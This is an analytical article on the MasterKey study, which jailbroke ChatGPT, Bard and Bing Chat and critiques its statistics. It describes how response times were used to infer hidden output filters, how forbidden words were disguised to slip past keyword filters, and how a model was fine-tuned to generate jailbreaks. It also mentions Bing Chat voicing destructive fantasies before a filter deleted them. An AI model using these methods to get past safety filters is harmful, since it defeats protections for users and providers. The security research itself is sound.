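# The MasterKey study of jailbreak defenses in ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat

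## What the study asked and how the chatbots resisted known jailbreaks

MasterKey is a study of jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that an AI chatbot gives an answer its provider forbids. A team led by researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore wanted to know why jailbreaks that worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT mostly failed on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and whether a language model could learn to write jailbreaks that worked on all three. They presented the results at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), an academic computer security conference that opened in San Diego on 26 February 2024.

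### Chatbots, their rules and their defenses

Each of these chatbots is a web service that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict which words come next. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies publish rules on what people may not use the chatbots for. OpenAI has a usage policy, Google applied its "AI Principles" to Bard, and Microsoft put its rules for Bing Chat in the terms of use.

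*MASTERKEY*, by Deng, Liu and colleagues, explains jailbreaking with an example in which a chatbot refuses a direct question about making and spreading malware, but answers it when it is placed inside a fictional scene about a villain's experiment. The scene is the jailbreak prompt, text that an attacker can reuse around any forbidden request. The request inside it is the prohibited question.

A provider can defend against this by training the model to refuse. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how OpenAI did so for GPT-4, the stronger of the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's judgments of sample answers so that it gives the kind they prefer. For safety, OpenAI added requests for harmful material to the training and had GPT-4 itself grade the replies against a written rubric. Training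 rewarded the model for refusing these requests and for answering harmless ones. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed and concluded that training should be combined with safeguards around the deployed model, such as monitoring for abuse.

A separate filter is one such safeguard. An input filter checks what the user sends, an output filter checks what the model writes, and Deng and colleagues call any such checking system a content moderator. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes one that used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to flag harmful content in both prompts and responses. Bing could then withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look much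 the same to a user, and much of the MasterKey study is an attempt to tell them apart.

The nine authors worked at NTU, the University of New South Wales, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Virginia Tech. Professor Liu Yang of NTU led them, according to NTU Singapore (2023). They posted an earlier version of their paper, *JAILBREAKER* by Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), to the preprint server arXiv on 16 July 2023. On 25 October they replaced it with a revision titled *MasterKey* (2023), though the abstract on arXiv kept the old name. Both versions give the same headline success rates, 21.58% for jailbreak prompts written by the team's trained model and 7.33% for existing ones.

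Every result for existing prompts is the same in the July preprint and the symposium paper, so these results describe the chatbots as they stood in mid-July 2023 or earlier. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in Bing in November 2023, before the symposium.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Before testing any attacks, Deng and colleagues compared what four chatbot providers prohibited: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and the Chinese company Baidu, which makes Ernie. They required each provider to have a detailed policy, offer a service open to the public, and run its own model instead of customizing someone else's. Bing Chat fits the last requirement poorly, because Microsoft stated in April 2023 that the new Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

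The researchers started from the categories in OpenAI's policy, matched the other companies' rules to them, and added a category whenever a rule did not fit. This gave ten prohibited scenarios. The text of the July preprint mentions eleven, but its table lists the same ten. The researchers then wrote five questions for each scenario and put them to the chatbots without any jailbreak prompt, to see whether the services enforced their rules.

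All four providers had and enforced written bans on four scenarios: illegal activity, harmful or abusive content, violations of rights and privacy, and adult content. They differed on the other six. In the table below, "written only" marks a rule that the chatbot did not enforce in the test, and "enforced only" marks a restriction with no written rule.

| Scenario | OpenAI | Bard | Bing Chat | Ernie |
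|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning and lobbying | written only | neither | neither | enforced only |
| Unauthorized legal, medical or financial advice | both | neither | neither | neither |
| High-risk government decisions | written only | neither | neither | both |
| Misleading content | neither | written only | written only | both |
| Inappropriate content | neither | both | written only | both |
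| Harm to national security and unity | neither | neither | neither | both |

OpenAI and Microsoft each left two of their written rules unenforced, and Google left one. Ernie enforced all of its written rules and one restriction they did not include. Deng and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect each service's intended use, its legal environment and the norms of its community.

Five questions are weak evidence that a rule is unenforced, and some of the questions were mild. The sample question for political campaigning is about winning over swing voters in a close election. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by much the same group, summarized OpenAI's rule as a ban on mass-produced or targeted campaign material, advocacy chatbots and lobbying tools. A chatbot that talks about swing voters does not obviously break that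 rule. Answering the sample questions for the four shared scenarios would more clearly break the rules (one is about robbing a bank), and the next experiment used only those scenarios.

### The test of 85 known prompts

For the experiment, Deng and colleagues gathered 85 existing jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a public website that collected them, and from the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which had sorted 78 prompts from the same website into types. All but two of those 78 used some form of pretending, such as giving the chatbot a role to play or describing a made-up experiment. Some also disguised the question as a different task, such as translation, or told the model that it was in a special mode without restrictions.

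The study tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT running on GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat. It dropped Baidu's Ernie because the chatbot worked best in Chinese, few jailbreak prompts existed in Chinese, and translating the English ones might have made them ineffective. Baidu also suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Many prompts addressed ChatGPT by name, so the researchers replaced that name with "Bard" or "Bing Chat Sydney" when testing those chatbots.

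The researchers put every prohibited question inside every prompt and repeated each combination for ten rounds, since a chatbot can answer the same text differently each time. With five questions in each of four scenarios, 85 prompts, ten rounds and four chatbots, this came to 68,000 queries. The researchers judged the answers by hand and counted a success whenever the chatbot attempted to answer the prohibited question, without checking whether what it wrote was correct. The success rates therefore measure how often the chatbots attempted to answer, not how often an attacker would have learned something useful. The researchers also report no figure for agreement between graders, and reading 68,000 answers at ten seconds each would take about 189 hours.

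The measure is the query success rate, *Q* = *S*/*T*, which divides the queries that succeeded (*S*) by all the queries the researchers sent (*T*). The table gives the successes in each scenario with the published rates.

| Scenario | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bing Chat | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 423 (24.88%) | 165 (9.71%) | 13 (0.76%) | 11 (0.65%) |
| Adult | 400 (23.53%) | 130 (7.65%) | 7 (0.41%) | 2 (0.12%) |
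| Illegal | 370 (21.76%) | 115 (6.76%) | 15 (0.88%) | 9 (0.53%) |
| Harmful | 243 (14.29%) | 75 (4.41%) | 8 (0.47%) | 5 (0.29%) |
| Average rate | 21.12% | 7.13% | 0.63% | 0.40% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the known jailbreak prompts seem to be effective only against ChatGPT. But that conclusion covers two models, and the prompts worked a third as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. They also worked 27 times on Bard and 43 times on Bing Chat, though no single prompt worked consistently on either.

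The published percentages do not match the stated design. Each cell covers one chatbot and one scenario, so it should contain 5 questions × 85 prompts × 10 rounds = 4,250 queries, and 400 successes would be 9.41%. The published figure is 23.53%, which is 400 divided by 1,700. The other fifteen cells also fit a denominator of 1,700. The paper does not explain the difference.

The figure of 1,700 has at least two possible explanations. The table may cover four rounds instead of ten (5 × 85 × 4), in which case the percentages are right but the whole table rests on 27,200 queries instead of 68,000. Or the researchers may have run all ten rounds but divided by the number of different question-and-prompt pairs across the four scenarios, which is also 1,700 (20 × 85). Every rate would then be two and a half times too high, and the corrected averages would be 8.45% for GPT-3.5, 2.85% for GPT-4, 0.16%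 for Bard and 0.25% for Bing Chat. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation, if either, is correct. The ranking of the chatbots and the ratios between their rates are the same under both, but the absolute rates are less certain, including the average of about 7.3% used as the baseline for the study's own generated prompts.

### Why Bard and Bing Chat held out

From the low rates for Bard and Bing Chat, Deng and colleagues deduced that both services had undisclosed jailbreak defenses. But the prompts may instead have been poorly suited to those services. Liu and colleagues had picked their 78 prompts because people had designed them to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, and those people had kept improving them. In one well-known family of prompts, an early version succeeded 93 times, while the latest, dated nine days later, succeeded in all 200 attempts. Liu and colleagues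 thought the early version did worse because OpenAI had learned to block it. Such prompts had, in effect, been repeatedly selected for success against ChatGPT but not against Bard, and changing the chatbot's name in the text does not correct for this.

Deng and colleagues partly accept this. Later in the paper, they cite these results as evidence that prompts designed for ChatGPT do not carry over to all other chatbots, to explain why they needed a new way to generate prompts. Both readings can be true, but if they are, 0.40% does not measure how strong Bard's defenses were, because nobody knows how well prompts developed against Bard would have worked.

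There is better evidence that Bing Chat had an extra defense. It ran on GPT-4, yet the known prompts succeeded on it about one eleventh as often as on OpenAI's own GPT-4 service. Because the two services used related models, the gap most likely comes from what Microsoft added. Its classifiers are an obvious candidate, but Microsoft also gave the model its own standing instructions, which a prompt tuned to ChatGPT might not have overridden. The data include no other service with a model related to Bard's, so the evidence that Bard had a hidden filter is weaker.

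The age of the prompts may also matter. In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues tried their 78 prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with five questions per scenario and five rounds. In the four scenarios the studies share, the prompts succeeded in 6,446 of 7,800 attempts on GPT-3.5 (about 83%) and 4,961 of 7,800 on GPT-4 (about 64%). In the MasterKey test, with a similar collection of prompts and at most a few months later, the rates were 21.12% and 7.13%. Differences in grading or in the questions may account for some of that drop, and the denominator problem makes its true size uncertain. But Deng and colleagues also note that many of the 85 prompts no longer worked on newer versions of the services. Jailbreak Chat was public, so OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could all read it. A company that had trained its model to refuse the prompts on that site, or had blocked them outright, would do well on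 this test but might still be vulnerable to new prompts.

When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 refused a jailbreak attempt, it named the policy that the request had broken, and it elaborated when the authors asked a follow-up question. Bard and Bing Chat replied only that they could not help, and they gave no feedback when asked for the specific violation. In their talk at the symposium, Deng and colleagues listed this as a practical obstacle, because only ChatGPT gave enough information about why a jailbreak had failed.

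The researchers count the difference as one of transparency, which is fair as a description of the user's experience. It is less reliable as an account of what happened inside the system, because a model's explanation of its own refusal is also generated text and may not match the actual cause. A bare, uniform reply could come from a filter that replaces the model's answer with a stock message, or from a model trained to refuse briefly. Since the wording of the refusals was consistent with both, the researchers looked at how long Bard and Bing Chat took to produce them.

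## Inferring hidden filters from response times

A language model writes one token at a time, so a long answer usually takes longer than a short one. Deng and colleagues noticed that Bard and Bing Chat took varying amounts of time to refuse jailbreak attempts, and guessed that the model was writing something before the refusal appeared. If so, the timing of a refusal may show when a check stopped the model.

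Deng and colleagues took the idea from time-based SQL injection, an attack on websites that use a database. An attacker who cannot see the database's answers inserts a command that makes it pause, for example for five seconds, if a guess about the database is correct. A slow reply confirms the guess. The comparison is inexact because the SQL attacker chooses a pause long enough to stand out, while Deng and colleagues had to work with delays that already varied by several seconds.

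Deng and colleagues modeled each service as a model that writes and a content moderator that can stop it. They wanted to know whether the moderator checked the user's prompt, the answer as the model wrote it, or the complete answer, and whether it looked for particular words or judged the meaning. The slides for their symposium talk list the moderator's existence as an assumption. None of their tests compares this assumption with the simpler possibility that the model had learned to refuse and wrote the refusals itself.

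### How closely time follows length

To check that response time depends on length, the researchers took five writing tasks from OpenAI's published examples and asked each chatbot for answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens. The chatbots roughly complied, with requests for 200 tokens producing averages between 198.5 and 231.6. The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between length and time, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The p-value in the table is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if length and time were unrelated.

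| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.567 | 0.838 | 0.762 | 0.465 |
| p-value | 0.009 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Mean time for 50 tokens | 5.8 s | 7.8 s | 3.3 s | 10.1 s |
| Mean time for 200 tokens | 9.4 s | 24.3 s | 8.5 s | 18.5 s |

Deng and colleagues call the correlation strong for all four services, which overstates it for Bing Chat. Bing Chat has the weakest correlation and is one of only two systems they went on to analyze. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear relationship with answer length accounts for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's response times and 58% in Bard's, but only 22% in Bing Chat's. One likely reason is that Bing Chat also searched the web. According to Microsoft, it sent the top search results to the model along with the user's prompt, and the time a search takes has little to do with the length of the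 answer.

Bing Chat's published p-value of 0.002 also seems inconsistent with the sample size. Five tasks at four lengths make 20 measurements. With that sample, a correlation of 0.567 gives a p-value of 0.009, as published, but Bing Chat's correlation of 0.465 would give about 0.04. A p-value of 0.002 would require about 40 measurements, and the paper does not mention a larger sample for Bing Chat.

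### The timing tests

For a baseline, the researchers gave Bard and Bing Chat two harmless questions in one prompt and asked for answers of equal length, totaling 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens. They then replaced one question with a prohibited one, placing it second and then first. In a final test, they told the chatbot to put a word that a filter would be expected to block at a set position in its response. The prompts for the first of these tests combined five sample questions with four jailbreak prompts from the earlier experiment, for a total of 20 test questions.

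The table shows mean response times in seconds, with p-values for the difference from the baseline in parentheses. When the prohibited question came first, every p-value was below 0.01.

| Chatbot and token length | Harmless baseline | Prohibited question second | Prohibited question first | Flagged word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 50 | 3.4 | 3.7 (0.04) | 1.1 | 3.7 (0.03) |
| Bard, 100 | 5.7 | 5.2 (0.69) | 1.2 | 4.5 (< 0.01) |
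| Bard, 150 | 7.8 | 8.3 (0.58) | 1.4 | 8.2 (0.56) |
| Bard, 200 | 10.5 | 10.1 (0.72) | 1.3 | 11.9 (< 0.01) |
| Bing Chat, 50 | 10.1 | 13.2 (< 0.01) | 4.4 | 12.6 (< 0.01) |
| Bing Chat, 100 | 13.4 | 13.4 (0.46) | 4.7 | 15.2 (< 0.01) |
| Bing Chat, 150 | 17.0 | 16.8 (0.21) | 4.5 | 18.5 (< 0.01) |
| Bing Chat, 200 | 20.2 | 21.6 (< 0.01) | 4.9 | 22.1 (< 0.01) |

The p-values come from a z-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the random variation expected in that difference. With *n* measurements in each group, the usual formula is *z* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/*n*), where *m* is a mean time and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary. The paper does not give *n*, but working backward from the z-values for the prohibited-first test gives roughly 200, which would fit 20 test questions repeated ten times.

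Some of the other z-values look unreliable. In three cells, the sign of the z-value contradicts the means beside it. For example, when the prohibited question comes second, Bard's mean at 200 tokens is slightly below the baseline, but the published z-value implies that it is above. The July preprint by Deng and colleagues contains the same timing results, including the errors, so these tests also date from mid-July 2023 or earlier.

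### Whether the services checked prompts

When the prohibited question comes second, a filter on the prompt should catch it before the model writes anything, so the refusal should arrive almost at once. A filter on the output alone would let the model answer the harmless request first, so the refusal should take about as long as the baseline. The researchers' example was a request for a love poem followed by a question about buying human organs.

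The refusals were not immediate. Deng and colleagues averaged the eight p-values, got 0.34, and interpreted this as no significant difference from the baseline. They concluded that neither service filtered input, although in their numbered finding they say only that the checks were "likely" on the output.

Averaging p-values is not a sound way to combine them. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) explains that the average of several p-values is not necessarily a p-value, though twice the average is. The simplest valid alternative is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Bing Chat's z-value of −5.84 at 50 tokens corresponds to a p-value of about five in a billion, or about 40 in a billion after multiplying by the eight tests. If the published z-value is right, the prohibited question changed the response time in at least one cell.

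But this error only slightly weakens the argument. The three cells that differ significantly from the baseline are all slower, by 0.3 to 3.1 seconds, and an early block would have made them faster. The times are also far from zero in every cell. It is fair to conclude that Bard and Bing Chat did not generally reject these mixed prompts immediately.

Both services may still have had an input filter. A service could flag a malicious prompt but let the model continue, perhaps checking the answer more strictly afterward. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not detect a filter that lets the model continue, but they call this design inefficient and say that their later experiments show neither service used it. Those experiments show that both services could refuse quickly, but not that they did so for every flagged prompt. A classifier could also have missed a prohibited question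 that followed a harmless one.

In case the services filtered input and output at the same time, the researchers also tried questions that mentioned a forbidden subject but called for a harmless answer, such as a yes-or-no question about the address of a pornographic website. The chatbots consistently answered "no" without any sign of filtering. But an input filter might reasonably let that question through, since it asks for nothing harmful and a filter that blocked every mention of pornography would also block questions about parental controls.

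Microsoft's account contradicts the conclusion for Bing Chat. In April 2023, Microsoft described classifiers that covered both prompts and responses, and it had designed additional prompt classifiers specifically for features such as chat. A flag did not have to produce an immediate refusal, since Bing could also change the subject. Microsoft also wrote that it was changing the product daily during the preview period, so it could have removed the prompt classifiers by the time of the tests. It seems more likely that a filter was present but did not block these particular prompts.

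The evidence for Bard is less direct. Google's *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI* describes an "extensive system of classifiers" and explains that Google's products will not respond if it identifies a prompt or output that breaks its rules. Deng and colleagues thought Bard lacked this kind of input filter. However, Google published the article after August 2023, and it covers Google's generative AI products in general. Google may have added the prompt check to Bard after the tests, or Bard may have had one that missed the test questions.

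### Whether checks ran during generation

The clearest result came from putting the prohibited question first. A service that checked only the complete answer should take about as long whichever question came first, but one that checked the text as the model wrote it could stop the model during the first answer and never reach the second. Bard's response times fell from a baseline of 3.4–10.5 seconds to 1.1–1.4 seconds, and Bing Chat's fell from 10.1–20.2 seconds to 4.4–4.9 seconds. The times also barely changed with the requested length. Deng and colleagues concluded that both services seemed to monitor answers during generation.

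The drop is too large for the statistical problems to matter. Its cause is less certain, because a model that writes its own short refusal would produce much the same pattern. If the harmless question came first, the model would write the poem and then decline the other request, which would take about as long as the baseline or slightly longer. If the prohibited question came first, the model could decline in one sentence and stop. This explanation requires the model to ignore the harmless request that followed, which is plausible if it treated the whole prompt as something to refuse.

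As a rough check, a straight line through Bard's four average baseline times gives about one second of fixed delay plus 0.047 seconds per token. At that rate, Bard could generate about two to nine tokens in 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. That is enough for a very short refusal, or for an output filter to act if the prohibited subject comes up immediately. Deng and colleagues observed that both chatbots tended to restate a question before answering it, which would put the subject in the opening words.

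Bing Chat is harder to explain. The same calculation gives a fixed delay of about 6.7 seconds, yet its refusals arrived in under five. On these figures, the model would have had no time to write either its own refusal or an answer for a filter to stop. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates below the shortest answer tested and Bing Chat's times varied widely. Bing Chat may also have skipped the web search for questions it was going to refuse, which would shorten the delay under any of the explanations. But a prompt classifier that acted before the search would fit these times well. It would have to catch the prohibited question when it came first and miss it when it came second, which an imperfect classifier could do.

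The text on the screen would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If the finished poem stayed on screen and a refusal followed it, the model probably wrote both. If a stock message replaced the poem, a filter probably removed it. The researchers' diagram shows the poem being replaced, but it illustrates their theory's prediction, and the paper reports only response times.

Users had already seen Bing Chat remove its own text. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with the chatbot in which it described destructive fantasies. LBC reported that one message disappeared and was replaced by a stock reply: "Sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to talk about this." According to BigDATAwire (2023), the chatbot's words vanished twice in that conversation. A model cannot erase text it has already sent, so another part of the service must have removed it. This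 is better evidence for an output filter in Bing Chat than the response times are. It does not show whether the filter ran continuously or only once a message was complete, and it has no bearing on Bard.

### Whether the filters matched keywords or meaning

In the last test, the researchers asked for a harmless 200-token answer, then told the model to include a flagged word at a chosen point, such as the 50th token. They assumed that a keyword filter would stop the model as soon as the word appeared, while a filter that judged meaning might need longer to process the context. With a keyword filter, the response time should therefore match the time the model takes to write an ordinary answer up to that point.

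The response times in the table rise with token length, from 3.7 to 11.9 seconds on Bard and from 12.6 to 22.1 seconds on Bing Chat. Deng and colleagues again average the p-values, get 0.07, and describe the difference from the baseline as not significant. They conclude that both services likely matched keywords as the model generated text.

Averaging the p-values matters more here because the argument depends on the two sets of times being the same. Seven of the eight cells differ from the baseline at the usual 5% level, including all four for Bing Chat. The exception is Bard at 150 tokens, whose p-value of 0.56 would bring the average to 0.07 even if the other seven were zero. Even a valid test that found no significant difference would not show that the times were equal. To show that, the researchers would have needed to say in advance how close the times had to be, then test whether they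 were that close.

The averages are still fairly close. Bing Chat took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds longer than the baseline, which could be the time needed to detect the word and send the refusal. Bard was slower at three lengths and 1.2 seconds faster at the fourth. With about 200 measurements per cell, small differences can be statistically significant, so the p-values alone do not rule out keyword matching.

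A more serious problem is that the table does not make clear what "token length" means in this test. The researchers' interpretation works if "50" means that the flagged word came at the 50th token of a longer response. If it means that the whole response was meant to be 50 tokens long, as in the baseline, times close to the baseline suggest that nothing stopped the model early. The description of the test favors the first meaning, but the table uses the same label for every test.

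Even on that reading, the test cannot distinguish a list of banned words from a classifier that judges meaning. A fast classifier could check each new piece of text and react at the same word, since that word makes the text objectionable. The researchers also report no comparison with an ordinary word at the same position, so they cannot show that the flagged word caused the response to end.

The MasterKey study also concludes that both services use semantic analysis as well as keyword matching, but no test isolates semantic analysis. Such a test would compare how a service treats harmful text with no flagged words and harmless text that contains some. The fast refusals in the previous test may suggest that something recognized a prohibited subject, but it could have been a keyword list, a classifier or the model's own training.

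The companies' descriptions suggest classifiers, which Microsoft and Google both mentioned by name. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* adds that its content-safety technology was essential to releasing chat in Bing. None of these accounts mentions keyword lists, but Microsoft also referred to "content filters" without explaining how they worked, and those could have included such lists.

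Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the design they inferred may not match the real one and call it "a valuable approximation". The published descriptions support part of it, since both companies checked outputs, but conflict with the claim that neither service checked prompts. The descriptions do not explain whether the checks ran while the model was writing or how the filters decided what to block, so they do not establish how the defenses of Bing Chat and Bard worked in mid-2023.

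## How well the automatically generated prompts worked

Deng and colleagues used their theory of the filters to write a jailbreak prompt by hand. They took a known role-play prompt that worked only on ChatGPT and added instructions for disguising forbidden words, so that a filter searching for those words would miss them. The new prompt worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat. This fits the idea that Bard and Bing Chat matched keywords, but the researchers do not report testing the new prompt without the disguise, so other changes to the text may explain the result.

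They then trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts in quantity, and gave it the same name as the study, MasterKey.

### How the team trained the model

MasterKey is a modified version of Vicuna-13B, an open language model. The training data began with the 85 known prompts and the hand-made one. The researchers replaced mentions of ChatGPT and OpenAI with general terms, then had ChatGPT write variants of the prompts. They first trained Vicuna to continue text from this collection, then to rewrite a prompt without changing its meaning, so MasterKey rephrases existing jailbreaks rather than inventing them from scratch.

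In the last stage, called reward-ranked fine-tuning, the researchers scored rewritten prompts by trying them on chatbots. A prompt earned one point for each target it jailbroke, so prompts that worked for several prohibited questions on several chatbots scored highest. The researchers then trained the model on good and bad rewrites to make good ones more likely.

### The test and its headline result

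MasterKey, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the original Vicuna each rewrote the 85 known prompts ten times, producing 850 prompts per model. The researchers combined every generated prompt with each of 20 prohibited questions and sent the results to the four chatbots, for a total of 272,000 queries (4 × 850 × 20 × 4).

Deng and colleagues also write that they repeated each experiment five times, which would make 1.36 million queries. Judging by the published percentages, they seem to have done so. Each percentage covers 850 prompts and five questions, or 4,250 queries per round. The figure for adult content on GPT-3.5 is 46.69%, which no whole number of successes out of 4,250 gives, but five rounds, or 21,250 queries, could give it. The paper does not explain who judged all these answers, which were at least four times as many as in the test of known prompts.

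The table shows query success rates in percent, averaged over the four scenarios. The columns show who wrote the prompts, and the rows show which chatbot received them.

| Chatbot | Known prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.06 | 23.56 | 32.74 | 2.69 | 43.71 |
| GPT-4 | 7.19 | 8.34 | 9.78 | 2.16 | 14.47 |
| Bard | 0.43 | 1.63 | 2.09 | 0.36 | 14.51 |
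| Bing Chat | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 0.27 | 13.63 |
| Mean | 7.33 | 8.72 | 11.53 | 1.37 | 21.58 |

The bottom row contains both success rates from the study's abstract, 21.58% for MasterKey and 7.33% for known prompts. Each is a plain average across the four chatbots, and GPT-3.5 alone accounts for half of MasterKey's total. Without GPT-3.5, MasterKey averages 14.2% and the known prompts 2.75%. MasterKey therefore worked less often on the three better-defended chatbots than the overall average suggests, but its advantage over known prompts was larger, about fivefold instead of threefold.

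The baseline is also uncertain, although it is reported to two decimal places. The rates for known prompts are almost the same as in the earlier test, and Bing Chat's are identical, so they probably have the same denominator problem. If both sets of rates are two and a half times too high, the true baseline is about 2.9%. MasterKey's success rate would then be about seven times the baseline, provided that its own rates are correct.

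Compared with known prompts, MasterKey's prompts roughly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but raised it 34-fold on Bard and 22-fold on Bing Chat. Known prompts had succeeded about 17 times as often on GPT-4 as on Bard, but the success rates of MasterKey's prompts on GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat were within one percentage point of each other. The ranking of these three systems under known prompts therefore depended largely on the prompts. Bard and Bing Chat may have had an extra layer of defense, but it gave them no visible advantage over GPT-4 once the attacker had prepared for it.

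Deng and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, these results are the first successful jailbreak of Bard and Bing Chat. Taken literally, that claim conflicts with their own data, because known prompts had already worked a few dozen times on each service, and prompts rewritten by GPT-4 worked on about 2% of attempts. The claim is more plausible if it means that nobody had reported a method that worked on these services at a substantial rate.

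### The comparison with other prompt writers

NTU Singapore's press release described MasterKey's prompts as "three times more effective than prompts generated by LLMs" (large language models). This holds only against the average success rate of the three other models that wrote prompts, which was 7.2%. Vicuna lowered that average because it often did not rewrite the prompt at all, and in one example it followed an instruction inside the text and printed a placeholder. MasterKey did 2.5 times as well as GPT-3.5 and only 1.9 times as well as GPT-4, the strongest alternative. It also did about three times as well as the known prompts, but people had written most of those.

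MasterKey's lead over GPT-4 also varied widely between chatbots. Its prompts succeeded 1.3 times as often as GPT-4's on GPT-3.5 and 1.5 times as often on GPT-4 itself, but seven times as often on Bard and nine times as often on Bing Chat. Deng and colleagues attribute the lead to specialized training. But MasterKey had also learned from the hand-made prompt, which already worked on Bard and Bing Chat, while the other models received only the 85 known prompts to rewrite. MasterKey may simply have learned to copy the researchers' own disguise into its rewrites, which could explain much of its lead on those two services. Giving GPT-4 the hand-made prompt as an example would have tested this.

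The reward stage gave MasterKey a further advantage over the other prompt writers, because only MasterKey learned which rewrites had succeeded against real chatbots. Both training and testing used the 85 known prompts. The paper does not say whether the reward stage used different questions from the 20 in the test, or different chatbots from the four in the test. If the questions and chatbots also overlapped, the test measured MasterKey's success on problems it had trained on, and its success on new questions could be lower.

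The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, a test called an ablation. The full model had the highest average success rate, a version without the reward stage came second, and a version called "no-finetune" came third. This supports their conclusion that both kinds of training helped. However, they describe both reduced versions as fine-tuned but lacking the reward stage. That cannot be right if the two differ, so it is unclear what training the weakest version received. Every version kept the hand-made prompt, so the ablation did not measure its contribution.

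### How many of the prompts worked

Deng and colleagues also define a prompt success rate, *J* = *G*/*P*. Here *G* counts the generated prompts that worked at least once, and *P* counts every generated prompt, whether it worked or not. This rate helps show whether many prompts worked occasionally or a few worked almost every time, which the query success rate alone does not show. They report a prompt success rate of 26.05% for MasterKey. Combined with its query success rate of 21.58%, this would mean that about a quarter of the prompts produced all the successes, and that those prompts worked in about 83% of their queries on average.

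That conclusion is unreliable because the 26.05% does not fit its definition. It equals the average of the paper's percentages for four chatbots: 38.2% for GPT-3.5, 42.3% for GPT-4, 11.2% for Bard and 12.5% for Bing Chat. If every prompt gets the same number of queries, the prompt success rate cannot be lower than the query success rate, because a prompt that works even once counts fully toward the prompt rate but counts toward the query rate only in proportion to how often it works. Yet three of the four percentages are lower than the matching query success rates. On GPT-3.5, 43.71% of queries succeeded, so at least 43.71% of the prompts must have worked at least once, but the paper gives 38.2%.

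The paper describes the four numbers in two ways, so their meaning remains unclear. It describes those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the share of all successes that came from the most effective prompts, and those for Bard and Bing Chat as the share of top prompts that led to a success. The researchers infer that a few very effective prompts were responsible for the results, especially on Bard and Bing Chat. That may be true, but if the numbers are shares of all successes, the lower values for Bard and Bing Chat suggest that successes there were less concentrated in a few prompts.

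Even a correctly calculated prompt success rate depends on how many times each prompt is tried. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). A prompt that works 1% of the time has an 18% chance of working at least once in 20 queries and a 63% chance in 100. More rounds of testing would therefore raise the prompt success rate even if the prompts were no better.

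Some comparisons of jailbreak methods have been distorted by giving one method more attempts per request than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for its own method, with 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, with one response per request. MasterKey's main measure, the query success rate, avoids this problem because it counts every query.

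### The test on Ernie

The researchers also ran a small experiment on Baidu's Ernie, which they had left out of the earlier test. They sampled 20 of the generated prompts, translated them and the 20 questions into simplified Chinese, and reported an average success rate of 6.45%. One round of the 400 combinations cannot give exactly that rate, but 129 successes over five rounds would.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the prompts work across languages and on other models. The 6.45% success rate on Ernie shows that some did. If Ernie was not among the targets in the reward stage, this is also the study's only evidence from a chatbot that MasterKey had not trained against. But the researchers did not test known prompts on Ernie for comparison, so the result does not show that MasterKey's training helped there. They also do not explain how they chose the 20 prompts, and choosing ones that had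 worked elsewhere would give a higher rate than choosing at random.

### What counted as a success

This test also counted any attempt to answer as a success, so its success rates can differ from how often an attacker would get useful help.

For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate 1,361 chatbot responses, most of them to jailbreaks, and compared the ratings with those of automated graders on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that only searched for phrases of refusal scored the responses 0.48 higher than the people did on average, and one that asked a language model whether the chatbot had refused scored them 0.35 higher. The researchers' own grader, StrongREJECT, scored them only 0.01 higher. It gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is.

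Counting non-refusals by searching for refusal phrases also ranked the jailbreaks wrongly. In Souly and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5, its ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. MasterKey's lead over other prompt writers could in principle have the same problem. However, the size of the error can't be carried over to MasterKey, because people read the answers in at least its test of known prompts, and they should catch nonsense that a phrase search would miss.

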